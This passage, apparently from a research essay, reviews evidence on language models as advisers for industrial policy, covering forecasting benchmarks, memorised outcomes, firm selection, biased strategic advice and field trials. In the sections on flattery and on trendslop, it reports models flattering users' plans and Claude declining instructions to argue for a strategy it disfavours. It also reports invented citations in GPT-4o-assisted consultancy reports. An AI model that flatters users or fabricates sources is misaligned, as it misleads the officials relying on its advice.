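Cowen's guess looks much better now. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one the institute measured would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the case for parity is weaker for them.

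ForecastBench has two types of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events, which make up most of what ministers worry about. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

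Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so improving machines are being compared with a fixed human benchmark. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute itself says that its statistical method for linking 2024 results to current ones grows less reliable with time.

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem, because professionals and automated forecasters (bots) compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. On a scale where 0 means equal skill, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals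 beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so it matters a great deal which bot a ministry uses.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. "Equal" seems right for the best systems. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, but he compared such results to exhibition matches. He thinks the machines' big advantage is research. For one question, the company's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files, and he says that analysis a model does in half an hour would take him a week.

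A good score on ForecastBench's market questions can also mislead, because forecasters see the market's price, which is itself a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that by August none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. So machines can use a good forecast about as well as the best people do, but a ministry deciding whether to back medical devices has no market price to start from.

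### When the model has already read the answer

Testing an adviser on past decisions would be much quicker, but a language model may already have learned how those decisions turned out. If a researcher told a model that it was 1973 and described South Korea, the model could recommend steel because it was trained on text about the Korean steel industry.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much economic data GPT-4o had memorized. They asked the OpenAI model, whose training data ended in October 2023, for figures from 1990 to early 2025, giving it little more than each figure's name and date.

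| What GPT-4o had to supply | Up to September 2023 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| S&P 500 share index on a given day, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Year of a set of newspaper headlines, share correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |

They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether growth in each quarter had exceeded 2.5%. The instruction made no visible difference: the model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. Past the real end of its training data it was right 40% of the time, though that figure covers only about six quarters.

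Removing identifying details works poorly too. Researchers removed the company name, dates, places and numbers from the transcript of an investor call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on how much any one model has memorized. If a model's training data included the outcome, a correct "forecast" could come from skill or from recall, and the answer alone can't show which. A wrong forecast is no more informative, since the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. Asking a model today whether Malaysia should have built a national car in 1980 therefore can't show whether it would have given a useful warning at the time.

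Their results also show how an easy benchmark can mislead. When they gave GPT-4o the index's two previous closing values, its average error after October 2023 fell from 16.87% to 0.64%, but it got the direction of the day's change right only 54% of the time. Share indexes, like export baskets, change slowly, so a forecast that copies the last value has a small average error.

A live test avoids the memory problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Their outcomes can't be in the training data, as the research group Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench. For the same reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting papers that claim victory over superforecasters on questions that had already closed. The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, as some researchers have done. A model trained on text up to 1995 could in principle give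 advice about 1996 without knowing what happened, but it would have much less text to learn from, so it might be a poor stand-in for a modern adviser.

### Picking firms in Ghana and Nigeria

Governments that back an industry usually have to choose which firms in it to support. There are also enough firms to test a judge's choices properly, but too few industries.

In 2010, Fafchamps and Woodruff ran a business-plan competition for small firms in Ghana to see whether expert panels or a survey could better identify those about to grow (*Identifying Gazelles*, 2014). According to *Gazelles in Ghana*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, 335 firms applied, 152 submitted plans, and 141 owners presented them to panels of up to four experienced business people and consultants. Each owner spoke for 15 minutes and answered questions for another 15. The survey asked about the owner and the firm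 and included reasoning and arithmetic tests.

The firms that the panels ranked higher had grown faster one and two years later. The survey explained more of the differences in growth than the rankings did, and its most useful part was its measure of the owner's ability. But the survey and rankings together explained more than either alone, so the judges had noticed something during the panels that the survey missed.

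Experts did less well in YouWiN!, a much larger competition run by the Nigerian government, which drew 23,844 applications in 2011. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone followed about 2,500 of the applicants who submitted a full business plan. The plans averaged 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges who knew Nigerian business had spent 30 to 45 minutes marking each one, without meeting the applicants or seeing their names.

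McKenzie and Sansone checked three years later which firms were operating, how many workers they had, and what their sales and profits were. They compared the judges' scores with a few simple models, including one based on the Ghana survey, and with three machine learning methods that could use 566 facts about each applicant. They fitted every method on 80% of the firms and tested it on the other 20%. They also tried predicting from single measures, such as the score on the Raven test, which uses 12 picture puzzles to measure abstract reasoning.

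The table's middle column shows the share of correct predictions about whether a firm without a grant would be operating. The last two columns show the total profit of the 10% of firms that each method ranked highest, as a multiple of what randomly picked firms would have earned.

| Method | Survival, share correct | Profit of picks, firms without grants | Profit of picks, firms with grants |
|---|---|---|---|
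| No information | 58.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Judges' scores | No better | About 2 | Below 1 |
| Raven test alone | 67.1% | 3 to 4 | About 4 |
| Model from the Ghana survey | 67.1% | 3 to 4 | About 2 |
| Machine learning | 60.2% to 66.2% | 3 to 4 | About 2 |

Picking firms by scores on twelve puzzles worked as well as using 566 variables, and both did better than the judges. The profit figures are uncertain because each list contained only about 21 firms. No method did well in absolute terms. The judges' favourites included 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth by profits or jobs, and most other methods found around 20%. Random picks would have found 10%.

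Judges helped in Ghana but not in Nigeria. The Ghanaian firms were nine years old on average, while most of the Nigerian applicants were trying to start a firm. The Ghanaian judges also met the owners. Either difference could explain the result, but the two studies can't separate their effects.

A government couldn't simply replace its judges with the better models. Some of the models' accuracy came from the applicants' age and sex, since men in their thirties did better, and choosing winners on that basis would be discrimination. Models that left out age and sex still beat the judges. The scores on the Raven puzzle test came from surveys after the awards, when nothing was at stake. If the test decided who got $50,000, applicants would practise for it.

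### Language models as investors

McKenzie and Sansone didn't have the text of the business plans, so their machines never read what the judges read. Language models can.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a live test on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money. GPT-5 condensed each into an anonymous summary of about 500 words. Each of 19 models predicted which project in every pair would raise more, judging each pair once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each of 346 managers made three of the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera without any software. The researchers published the forecasts before the results came in.

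| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

This is a strong result for the models, and memorization can't explain it. The gap between the best model and the best investor is a little less certain than it looks, with a 6% chance of arising by luck. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and nobody knew beforehand that it would be. The average model scored 0.51, only slightly ahead of the best investor. A ministry would have to choose its model in advance, and some models that lead on general benchmarks came near the bottom here.

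The managers ranked the projects poorly overall but were good at picking the biggest fundraisers. The five most popular projects raised nearly 90% of all the money, so an investor mostly needed to find those five. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. Twelve of the forecasters, eleven of them language models, scored above 83%, and the rest did no better than chance on this measure. New exports are also dominated by a few big winners, so a planner should care more about whether an adviser finds those than about whether it ranks the other candidates correctly.

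Kickstarter suits a language model, however, because a project succeeds there if its written pitch attracts enough backers within a few weeks. The test doesn't show whether the product worked or the firm survived, which is what the Nigerian study measured.

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested models on something closer to that, predicting which company founders would succeed. Only 1.9% of founders in its market benchmark did. Founders picked by Y Combinator, a well-known American backer of start-ups, succeeded at 1.7 times that rate, and those picked by leading investment firms at 2.9 times. The model DeepSeek-V3 achieved more than six times the benchmark rate, though almost nine in ten of its picks still failed.

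This test used past cases, so the models' training data may have included how the companies turned out. Disguising founders gives limited protection, as the Ethan Allen transcript shows. GPT-4o was also best at recalling the prices of prominent shares, and people write more about successful founders, so memory would help a model most with the cases that count as correct. I would put much more weight on the Kickstarter study, although it is small.

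### From a three-month question to a ten-year industry

Some of the skills that win forecasting contests should carry over to industrial policy. A good forecaster starts with how often similar events have happened, checks recent news and avoids overconfidence. A planner judging a proposed battery industry needs to do the same.

Forecasting and picking firms provide very different feedback. Fafchamps and Woodruff cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who think expert forecasts are likely to be good under three conditions: the outcomes are reasonably predictable, the experts have made many such judgements, and they quickly learn whether they were right. ForecastBench comes close to meeting the last two, as at least 225 dataset questions typically settle within about ten days of a system's entry.

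The hypothetical adviser who raised the success rate of new exports from 25% to 35% would need about 75 bets before the expected lead was twice the margin that luck normally produces. Even then, the adviser would show such a lead only about half the time. A ministry that backs three new industries a year would take 25 years to place 75 bets and another ten to see how the last ones turned out, and by then it would have replaced the adviser many times.

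There is a little evidence on forecasting skill over longer periods, though it covers about three years rather than ten. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, about risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. The superforecasters' proven record on short-term questions gave them no clear advantage over the experts.

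An industrial planner also has few comparable cases to learn from. In the Nigerian study, machine learning became clearly less accurate when trained on fewer than about 250 firms. No planner has 250 past attempts by similar countries to build a shipbuilding industry, and those that exist happened under different technologies and trade rules. Forecasters do especially badly when the future stops resembling the past. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems within the year, and AI then solved one. The fields a ministry chooses between, such as chips, batteries and software, may change just as abruptly.

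The hardest difference is that the planner's own decision changes the outcome, so, as with Southland's car parts, the ministry needs one forecast of what happens with support and another of what happens without it. These are called conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year before Alexander wrote, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

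Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because governments may back industries that were about to grow anyway, and nobody sees what would have happened without the support. Researchers at the institute are trying to address this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

A Nigerian grant competition chose 720 of its 1,200 winners by lottery from the semi-finalists, so researchers could compare them with similar applicants who lost. The grants averaged almost $50,000 and raised firms' survival, jobs, sales and profits. After three years, firms that the judges had scored higher had not gained more from the grants than firms scored lower. The grants also made several traits that helped forecast results among the losers much less useful for forecasting results among the winners.

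A government can't run a randomized trial of having a steel industry, but it can ask its adviser to forecast whether each step a plan depends on will happen by a set date, such as whether a foreign partner will sign by March or the first factory will pass a buyer's inspection within a year. The ministry could score these forecasts soon enough to stop a failing project early, though it couldn't tell from them whether the industry was worth having.

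## The strategic advice language models give

Advising a ministry on which industry to support is harder for a language model than competing in a forecasting contest, because the model must choose which options to mention instead of just putting a probability on a question someone else wrote. Researchers who test this kind of open-ended advice have repeatedly found that models recommend much the same things to everyone.

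### Seven business choices

The best-known test is in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (2026), by the business scholars Romasanta, Thomas and Levina. They had seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, choose between two strategies for a company. Over about 15,000 trials, they varied the wording of the question and the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates. They expected the choices to vary too if the models were responding to each company's situation.

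The choices hardly varied. The table combines summaries of the results from the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* and *The Wrong Question*, published by the business newsletter The Profit Elevator.

| Trade-off | What most models chose | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive products or low cost | Distinctive products | |
| Using technology to help workers or to replace them | Helping them | |
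| Long-term or short-term results | Long-term | |
| Local or central decisions | Local | |
| Gradual or radical innovation | Gradual | |
| Collaborating or competing with rivals | Collaborating | DeepSeek's latest model chose competing |
| Exploring new ground or exploiting existing strengths | Split | ChatGPT leaned towards exploring, most others towards exploiting |

The researchers call this pattern "trendslop", meaning a preference for fashionable ideas over ones that fit the case. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons changed little. Detailed descriptions of the company helped only modestly, with a shift of about 11% according to the newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief.

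Giving the same answer every time is not necessarily a mistake, since most of the favoured options are sensible defaults and nobody knows the right answer for an imaginary conglomerate. But the bias against competing on cost could matter for poor countries. A model with this bias might have advised Bangladesh's shirt makers to develop a distinctive brand instead of competing on low wages.

When not forced to choose, the models often recommended pursuing both options. A ministry should be wary of that answer, since low-income countries already target 13 industries on average.

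A small replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, found that context can matter more. It ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the trade-offs. Adding details about the organisation could completely reverse GPT-4o's advice, and with those details GPT-4o gave a direct answer 98% of the time, up from 72%. The study had only 240 runs, about ten for each combination of model, trade-off and prompt, so it is mainly a reason to repeat the larger test.

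The order of the options also affects the answer. In the main study, reversing the order made some results less clear but didn't change the overall picture. Columbia Business School reports that two of its professors, Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia, found stronger effects, with ChatGPT and similar models overwhelmingly favouring the first option in a question. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, 42 models chose between pairs of words with no right answer and picked the first word about 60% of the time.

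A ministry that lists its candidate industries alphabetically may therefore be giving aerospace a small advantage over textiles. It can easily correct for this by asking the question in both orders, as Csaszar and colleagues did with their Kickstarter projects, and treating a choice that changes with the order as a tie.

### A preference for AI

Some of this advice favours the AI industry. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 11 models 20 questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to pursue and what kind of company to start, wording each question five ways. AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists and usually came first in those.

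AI appeared in nearly every list about studies and start-ups but in only 41% of the lists about investment, the domain closest to a ministry's question. That figure may understate how often models would recommend AI to a ministry, because some investment questions asked about asset classes such as shares and bonds, where "AI" would be an odd answer.

Ranking AI first could still be right, since AI has been a very good investment for many people. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments to compare the models' answers with official records.

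In the first, the models estimated salaries for American jobs. The researchers took 495 pairs of jobs, one in AI and one not, matched on occupation, state, industry and year. They then swapped the job titles and changed nothing else. Giving a job the AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more, so the models exaggerated a real difference.

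In the second, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials American college programmes had awarded in a year. They overestimated the number for AI programmes by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. This result is less precise, with a plausible range of 13% to 46%. Many AI programmes are new, and about a third of the yearly records in the sample showed no credentials.

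None of these experiments covered industrial projects, but a bias of similar size could change a close decision. Suppose a food-processing plant is worth 210 million to a country and a data centre is worth 200 million. An adviser that overvalues anything related to AI by 7%, roughly the excess found in the salary test, would value the data centre at 214 million and recommend it, costing the country 10 million. If the data centre were worth only 150 million, the same bias would not change the recommendation.

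The lists may do more damage than the estimates, because a ministry can't compare an industry that nobody suggested. The wording of the prompts contributes to the narrow lists, since they all asked for the best or most promising options now, and other research finds that such words make models mention AI more often. A ministry might get a more varied list by asking which industries could employ 50,000 people with secondary schooling within ten years.

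Recent models also show the bias. The panel included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, which date from April to July 2026, and every model overestimated AI in both experiments. However, the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and gave them no web search. A ministry would normally use both, and the results don't show how much of the bias would remain if it did.

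### Advice for a particular country

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a government's situation. It had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. In both countries, the models were biased toward housing and youth unemployment, which get a lot of public attention, over pensions and long-term healthcare spending. The models differed mainly in whether they concentrated the money or spread it out, and they did not divide into American and Chinese groups.

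The paper concludes that the bias comes from the training data, which reflects public debate. That is plausible, though similar answers from different models don't prove it. If it is true, models may most overstate the importance of the problems ministers already hear about every day.

*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) examined language models' advice on computing skills for ten African countries and checked each answer for mentions of the local tech industry, language or culture, national policy, and local institutions. Six models gave 30 answers about Egypt, South Africa, Senegal, Tunisia and Kenya. One of the 30 mentioned national policy, and three mentioned a local institution. Four of the six answers about Egypt contained none of the four kinds of local detail.

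Those models are now old, and a ministry could supply the missing documents itself. It can also test its own adviser the way the salary researchers tested theirs, by replacing the country's name and figures with those of a very different country, asking again, and counting how many recommendations change.

### Twenty countries, one recommendation

Advice that is right for each country separately can be wrong for them as a group. In an invented example, 20 countries are each considering a battery plant that costs 100 million. The world market has room for five plants, so each is worth 200 million if five or fewer are built. If more are built, they share a total of 1,000 million.

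Any country that builds a battery plant while the others stay out gains 100 million, so an adviser that looks at one country at a time recommends a plant to all 20. If they all follow the advice, each plant is worth 50 million and each country loses 50 million.

Suppose there are also three duller products: pumps, floor tiles and animal feed. A plant for any of them also costs 100 million, and each market has room for five, but a plant is worth only 150 million. If a market has more than five plants, they share 750 million.

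| How the 20 countries choose | Combined gain |
|---|---|
| All build batteries | −1,000 million |
| Five countries build each product | 1,250 million |
| Each country picks one of the four at random | About 760 million on average |

The battery recommendation would be the best answer to the question each ministry asked, but drawing lots does better by about 1.8 billion. The adviser's mistake is that it doesn't account for the other countries getting the same advice.

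The example exaggerates the danger in some ways. Real countries differ, ministries often ignore advice, and a country can see its neighbours building factories before it builds its own. Buyers everywhere would also gain from the cheap batteries. But factories take years to build, and Chinese cities crowded into the same industries without advice from language models.

An adviser could learn some of what other governments plan from their public announcements. A ministry can at least ask how the recommendation would change if ten other countries followed it, in which case the battery plant would no longer be a good recommendation.

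### Are human consultants any better?

Consultants also sell similar advice to many clients. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consulting firms often give governments only an "impression of value". Stojkoski and Hidalgo's complaint about identical advice to very different countries also concerns advice in general, not language models specifically.

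Romasanta and colleagues tested only models, so their results can't show whether models give more uniform advice than consultants do. They compare the models to a newly qualified MBA who repeats whatever is popular. Human advice can also be specific, as Costa Rica's was in 1996.

There is still reason to expect more uniform advice from models, because a few companies make the ones that most people use and anyone can consult them for almost nothing. The 11 models in the pro-AI study came from nine companies and all leaned the same way, so a second opinion from another provider is less useful than it seems.

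Consultants also use language models, so the two kinds of adviser are becoming harder to separate. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department. The report cited publications that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o. Later that year journalists found citations of non-existent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had sold to the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador for about C$1.6 million.

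The Australian department said that the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, but then it is unclear what the references contributed. Invented sources are among the easier faults to catch because anyone with library access can look them up, but a list of fashionable industries with accurate footnotes would pass the same check. Because Australia had hired a firm rather than asking a chatbot itself, it could demand a refund.

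### Flattery of the user's own plan

Ministers often have a plan already and want an opinion on it. Language models tend to judge the user's ideas too favorably, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training on people's ratings of answers. Sharma and co-authors, whose work the pro-AI study cites, found that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

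A flattering adviser's approval is almost no evidence that a plan will succeed. Suppose that a quarter of all plans for new industries would succeed. A flattering adviser endorses 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, while a stricter adviser endorses 70% of the good plans and 30% of the bad. A plan endorsed by the flattering adviser then has a 28% chance of success, compared with 25% for all plans and 44% for those endorsed by the stricter adviser. These rates are invented, and a ministry would have to measure its own adviser's rates by asking it to assess old plans, preferably obscure ones whose outcomes the model is unlikely to have memorized.

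In the small replication of the trendslop study, GPT-4o failed 27.5% of the time when directly instructed to argue for the strategy it would not normally favour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 75% of the time. Claude kept recommending collaboration even when told to argue for all-out competition. A model that resists such instructions may be less likely to endorse a minister's pet project, but it is also worse at building the case against its own advice, which is one of the things a planner most needs.

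A simple precaution is to hide which plan is the minister's. An official can present three plans as proposals from other countries and ask the model for the weakest points of each.

### Firms that took advice from AI

The evidence so far concerns what models recommend. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers have to give it to some people and not others, and compare their results later. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the main trial, which took place in Kenya in 2023. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners and gave a random half of them a business adviser on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4 with instructions to suit its advice to small Kenyan firms. The other half got a standard business guide, which people in such studies rarely read.

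The adviser made no detectable difference to average sales and profits over the next two months. But firms that had been doing better than the median before the trial gained about 15%, while those below it lost nearly 10%.

There is better evidence that the advice harmed weaker firms than that it helped stronger ones. If the advice had no effect, a loss as large as the weaker firms' would occur less than 1% of the time, and a gain as large as the stronger firms' 7% of the time. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that high performers "may have benefited".

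The published paper also explains the split differently from the 2024 draft, which suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. It concludes that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that every owner received generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more, along with ideas that suited the particular business. Weaker owners tended to follow the generic tips, which raised their costs and reduced their margins. Among the stronger owners, one who ran a car wash began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and another who ran an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

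If that explanation is right, ministries with few good analysts would get the same mixture of fashionable and useful suggestions as everyone else and be the least able to tell them apart. But the result may not carry over to ministries, because running a car wash is very different from choosing an industry, and GPT-4 is a 2023 model. The researchers also found the explanation by searching through their data afterwards, so it deserves less confidence than the split itself.

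*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a newer trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups, reports much larger gains. All of the firms received AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A random group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, with the largest gains among the most successful firms.

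There is good evidence that AI can help firms, but the helpful advice came from case studies of other companies. Start-ups that had the same models without the case studies did much worse. A ministry might likewise gain more from seeing how other governments use AI than from buying a better model.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. This suggests AI can stand in for a colleague on a well-defined creative task, though the experiment assessed the proposals, not how the products sold.

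More trials with small firms are under way. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, a registered trial, will track sales, jobs and management. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, is helping to test a voice chatbot with 1,200 small enterprises in Tanzania. These trials should show whether the split found in Kenya appears elsewhere and with newer models.

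### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to give the model more information. The Kenyan researchers suggest giving an adviser a firm's own accounts so that it can filter out generic tips. In the trendslop tests, adding descriptions of the company changed the advice little, though a description contains much less detail than a set of accounts or a ministry's files.

Another approach is to make the model follow a procedure. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested three older models on a standard problem in which a seller must decide how much stock to order before knowing demand. They looked for five known human biases and recommended prompts with explicit rules to keep the models from relying on rough shortcuts. This approach suits problems with a known formula, but nobody has one for choosing an industry.

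A more ambitious remedy is to let a model test policies in a simulated economy before it recommends one. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, October 2026) connects a small language model to six standard economic simulators of the kind central banks use. The model receives the state of the economy and picks an action, such as a change in interest rates. The simulator calculates the next quarter and scores how close inflation, output and other variables are to their targets. Training rewards actions that lead to better scores, regardless of how well the model writes.

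The researchers have built the system but don't yet have results on whether the training works. They have tested the scoring by choosing actions themselves. In a simulated recession, where the textbook response is to cut interest rates, a small cut scored slightly worse than doing nothing (219 against 216, where lower is better) and a larger cut scored much worse (248). The score covered only a short period, while the benefits of a cut take longer to arrive, so a model trained on it would learn to do nothing. This problem would be much worse for industrial policy, since South Korea's export gains took a decade to appear in full.

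In *Economic World Model* (November 2026), a language model proposed several tax or pension policies, ran each through a simulated economy and chose the one with the best outcome. This achieved higher GDP than the same approach without the simulation, both in normal times and when the researchers added an epidemic. The result is encouraging, but the GDP was also simulated, which gave an advantage to the model that could test policies in a simulator first. It would lose some of that advantage in a real economy that behaved differently.

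Taxes and pensions are also easier to simulate than new industries. Governments have changed tax rates many times, and a simulator's builders can use the results. They would have to guess the costs of an industry that a country has never tried. Simulation could still catch one of the faults described here, because a program given the size of the battery market can calculate what happens when 20 countries enter it.

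## Whether officials act on better information

It would be hard to run an experiment that gave good advice about industries to only some ministries, so the best evidence on whether officials use information comes from more ordinary decisions, such as how a town collects its taxes or which firms an inspector audits.

### Mayors and reminder letters

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each with an elected mayor who has wide control over local policy, so a researcher can experiment on hundreds of small governments at once. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 1,818 mayors attending a national conference. They invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session about research on a simple policy of sending people letters that remind them to pay their taxes. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.

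The researchers surveyed town officials 15 to 24 months later. Of the towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points.

Most of the invited mayors didn't attend, so the invitation itself raised the use of letters by only about 4 percentage points. If the mayors who came were as likely as the others to be using letters already, roughly 15% of the attendees who weren't using them started to. That is a good result for a 45-minute session, but most of these mayors still didn't adopt the letters.

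Reminder letters are also close to the best case for information changing what officials do. They cost little, and they bring in money for the mayor's own budget, which was tight because of Brazil's fiscal crisis. No organised group loses a subsidy when a town sends them. Mayors who couldn't stand for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, which suggests that mayors wanted the result regardless of re-election.

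Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked as well. If so, mayors might also follow bad advice from a source they trust. Here the source was their national association, together with researchers from well-known universities. The session probably did more than remind mayors that taxes matter, because it did not make towns more likely to offer taxpayers financial incentives.

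They also ask why mayors hadn't already found this useful research themselves. A language model makes that search much easier, but only for mayors who think to ask it.

### Good news and margins of error

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. To see a result, officials could give up some of their lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They then moved their estimates of the programme's effect towards the study's finding, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

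The officials paid more for large studies. They also gave those studies more weight, but the increase was smaller than statistical theory would suggest. They valued studies from rich and poor countries equally. A poor country's ministry might therefore not question enough whether an adviser's South Korean evidence applies there.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran similar experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers initially expected more from development programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, even though they knew less about the programmes. When shown evaluation results, participants responded more to good news than to bad and paid little attention to confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. Vivalt calls the second habit "variance neglect" in a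 paper of that title.

Variance neglect could lead officials to give an imprecise forecast too much weight. In a hypothetical example, officials expect a scheme to raise exports by 5%, with a typical error of 5 points, and a new forecast puts the effect at 15%. If the forecast's typical error is also 5 points, they should settle on 10%. If it is 15 points, the forecast should get a tenth of the weight and they should settle on 6%. Officials who ignore the forecast's error would settle on 10% in both cases, so they may still be overconfident even when an adviser reports its uncertainty honestly.

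Officials who give good news more weight than bad could keep a failing policy going too long, even if nobody lobbies to keep it. Suppose they think a protected carmaker has a 60% chance of becoming competitive. They then receive three good reports, each of which should double the odds, and three bad ones, each of which should halve them. The reports cancel out, so the chance should still be 60%. But if officials double the odds for each good report and cut them by only 30% for each bad one, they will put the chance at about 80%.

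The evidence for this bias is mixed, because Hjort and colleagues looked for it among the Brazilian officials and found little sign. Neither study tested people who had staked their careers on the programme in question, as ministers often have.

### Smart specialisation in Europe

The European Union's "smart specialisation" programme comes closer to industrial policy. From 2014, regions had to write a strategy naming the areas in which they could develop an advantage before receiving certain EU funds. The EU made more than €67 billion available to support the strategies. Regions were supposed to build on local strengths to move into new activities, and to consult local businesses and researchers about which to choose.

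The regions' choices are an imperfect test of whether officials use data. Researchers had already developed measures of relatedness, and regional employment records were available, but very few regions used formal tools. Most relied on focus groups and lists of strengths and weaknesses, so their choices mainly show how well officials do without an elaborate adviser.

Deegan, Broekel and Fitjar (2021), in *Searching through the Haystack*, calculated what such an adviser might have told 128 regions about 66 industries. They measured relatedness from regional employment, and complexity from the skills each industry's jobs require, on a scale from vehicle cleaners at the bottom to physicists and astronomers at the top. The table shows how each factor changed the odds that a region chose an industry (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't).

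| Factor | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| One more point of relatedness | Up 2% to 8% |
| One more point of complexity | Up 1% to 2% |
| Relatedness and complexity together | No extra effect |
| Another region in the same country chose the industry | Up 4% |
| A neighbouring region chose it | No clear effect |
| The industry employs more of the region's workers | No clear effect |

Regions tended to pick related industries and complex ones, even without the scores. The theory recommends favouring complex industries more when they are also related to local strengths, but regions didn't do this. They also seem to have judged industries one at a time instead of as a set. A relatedness chart could have helped with the first problem, if officials had wanted to use it.

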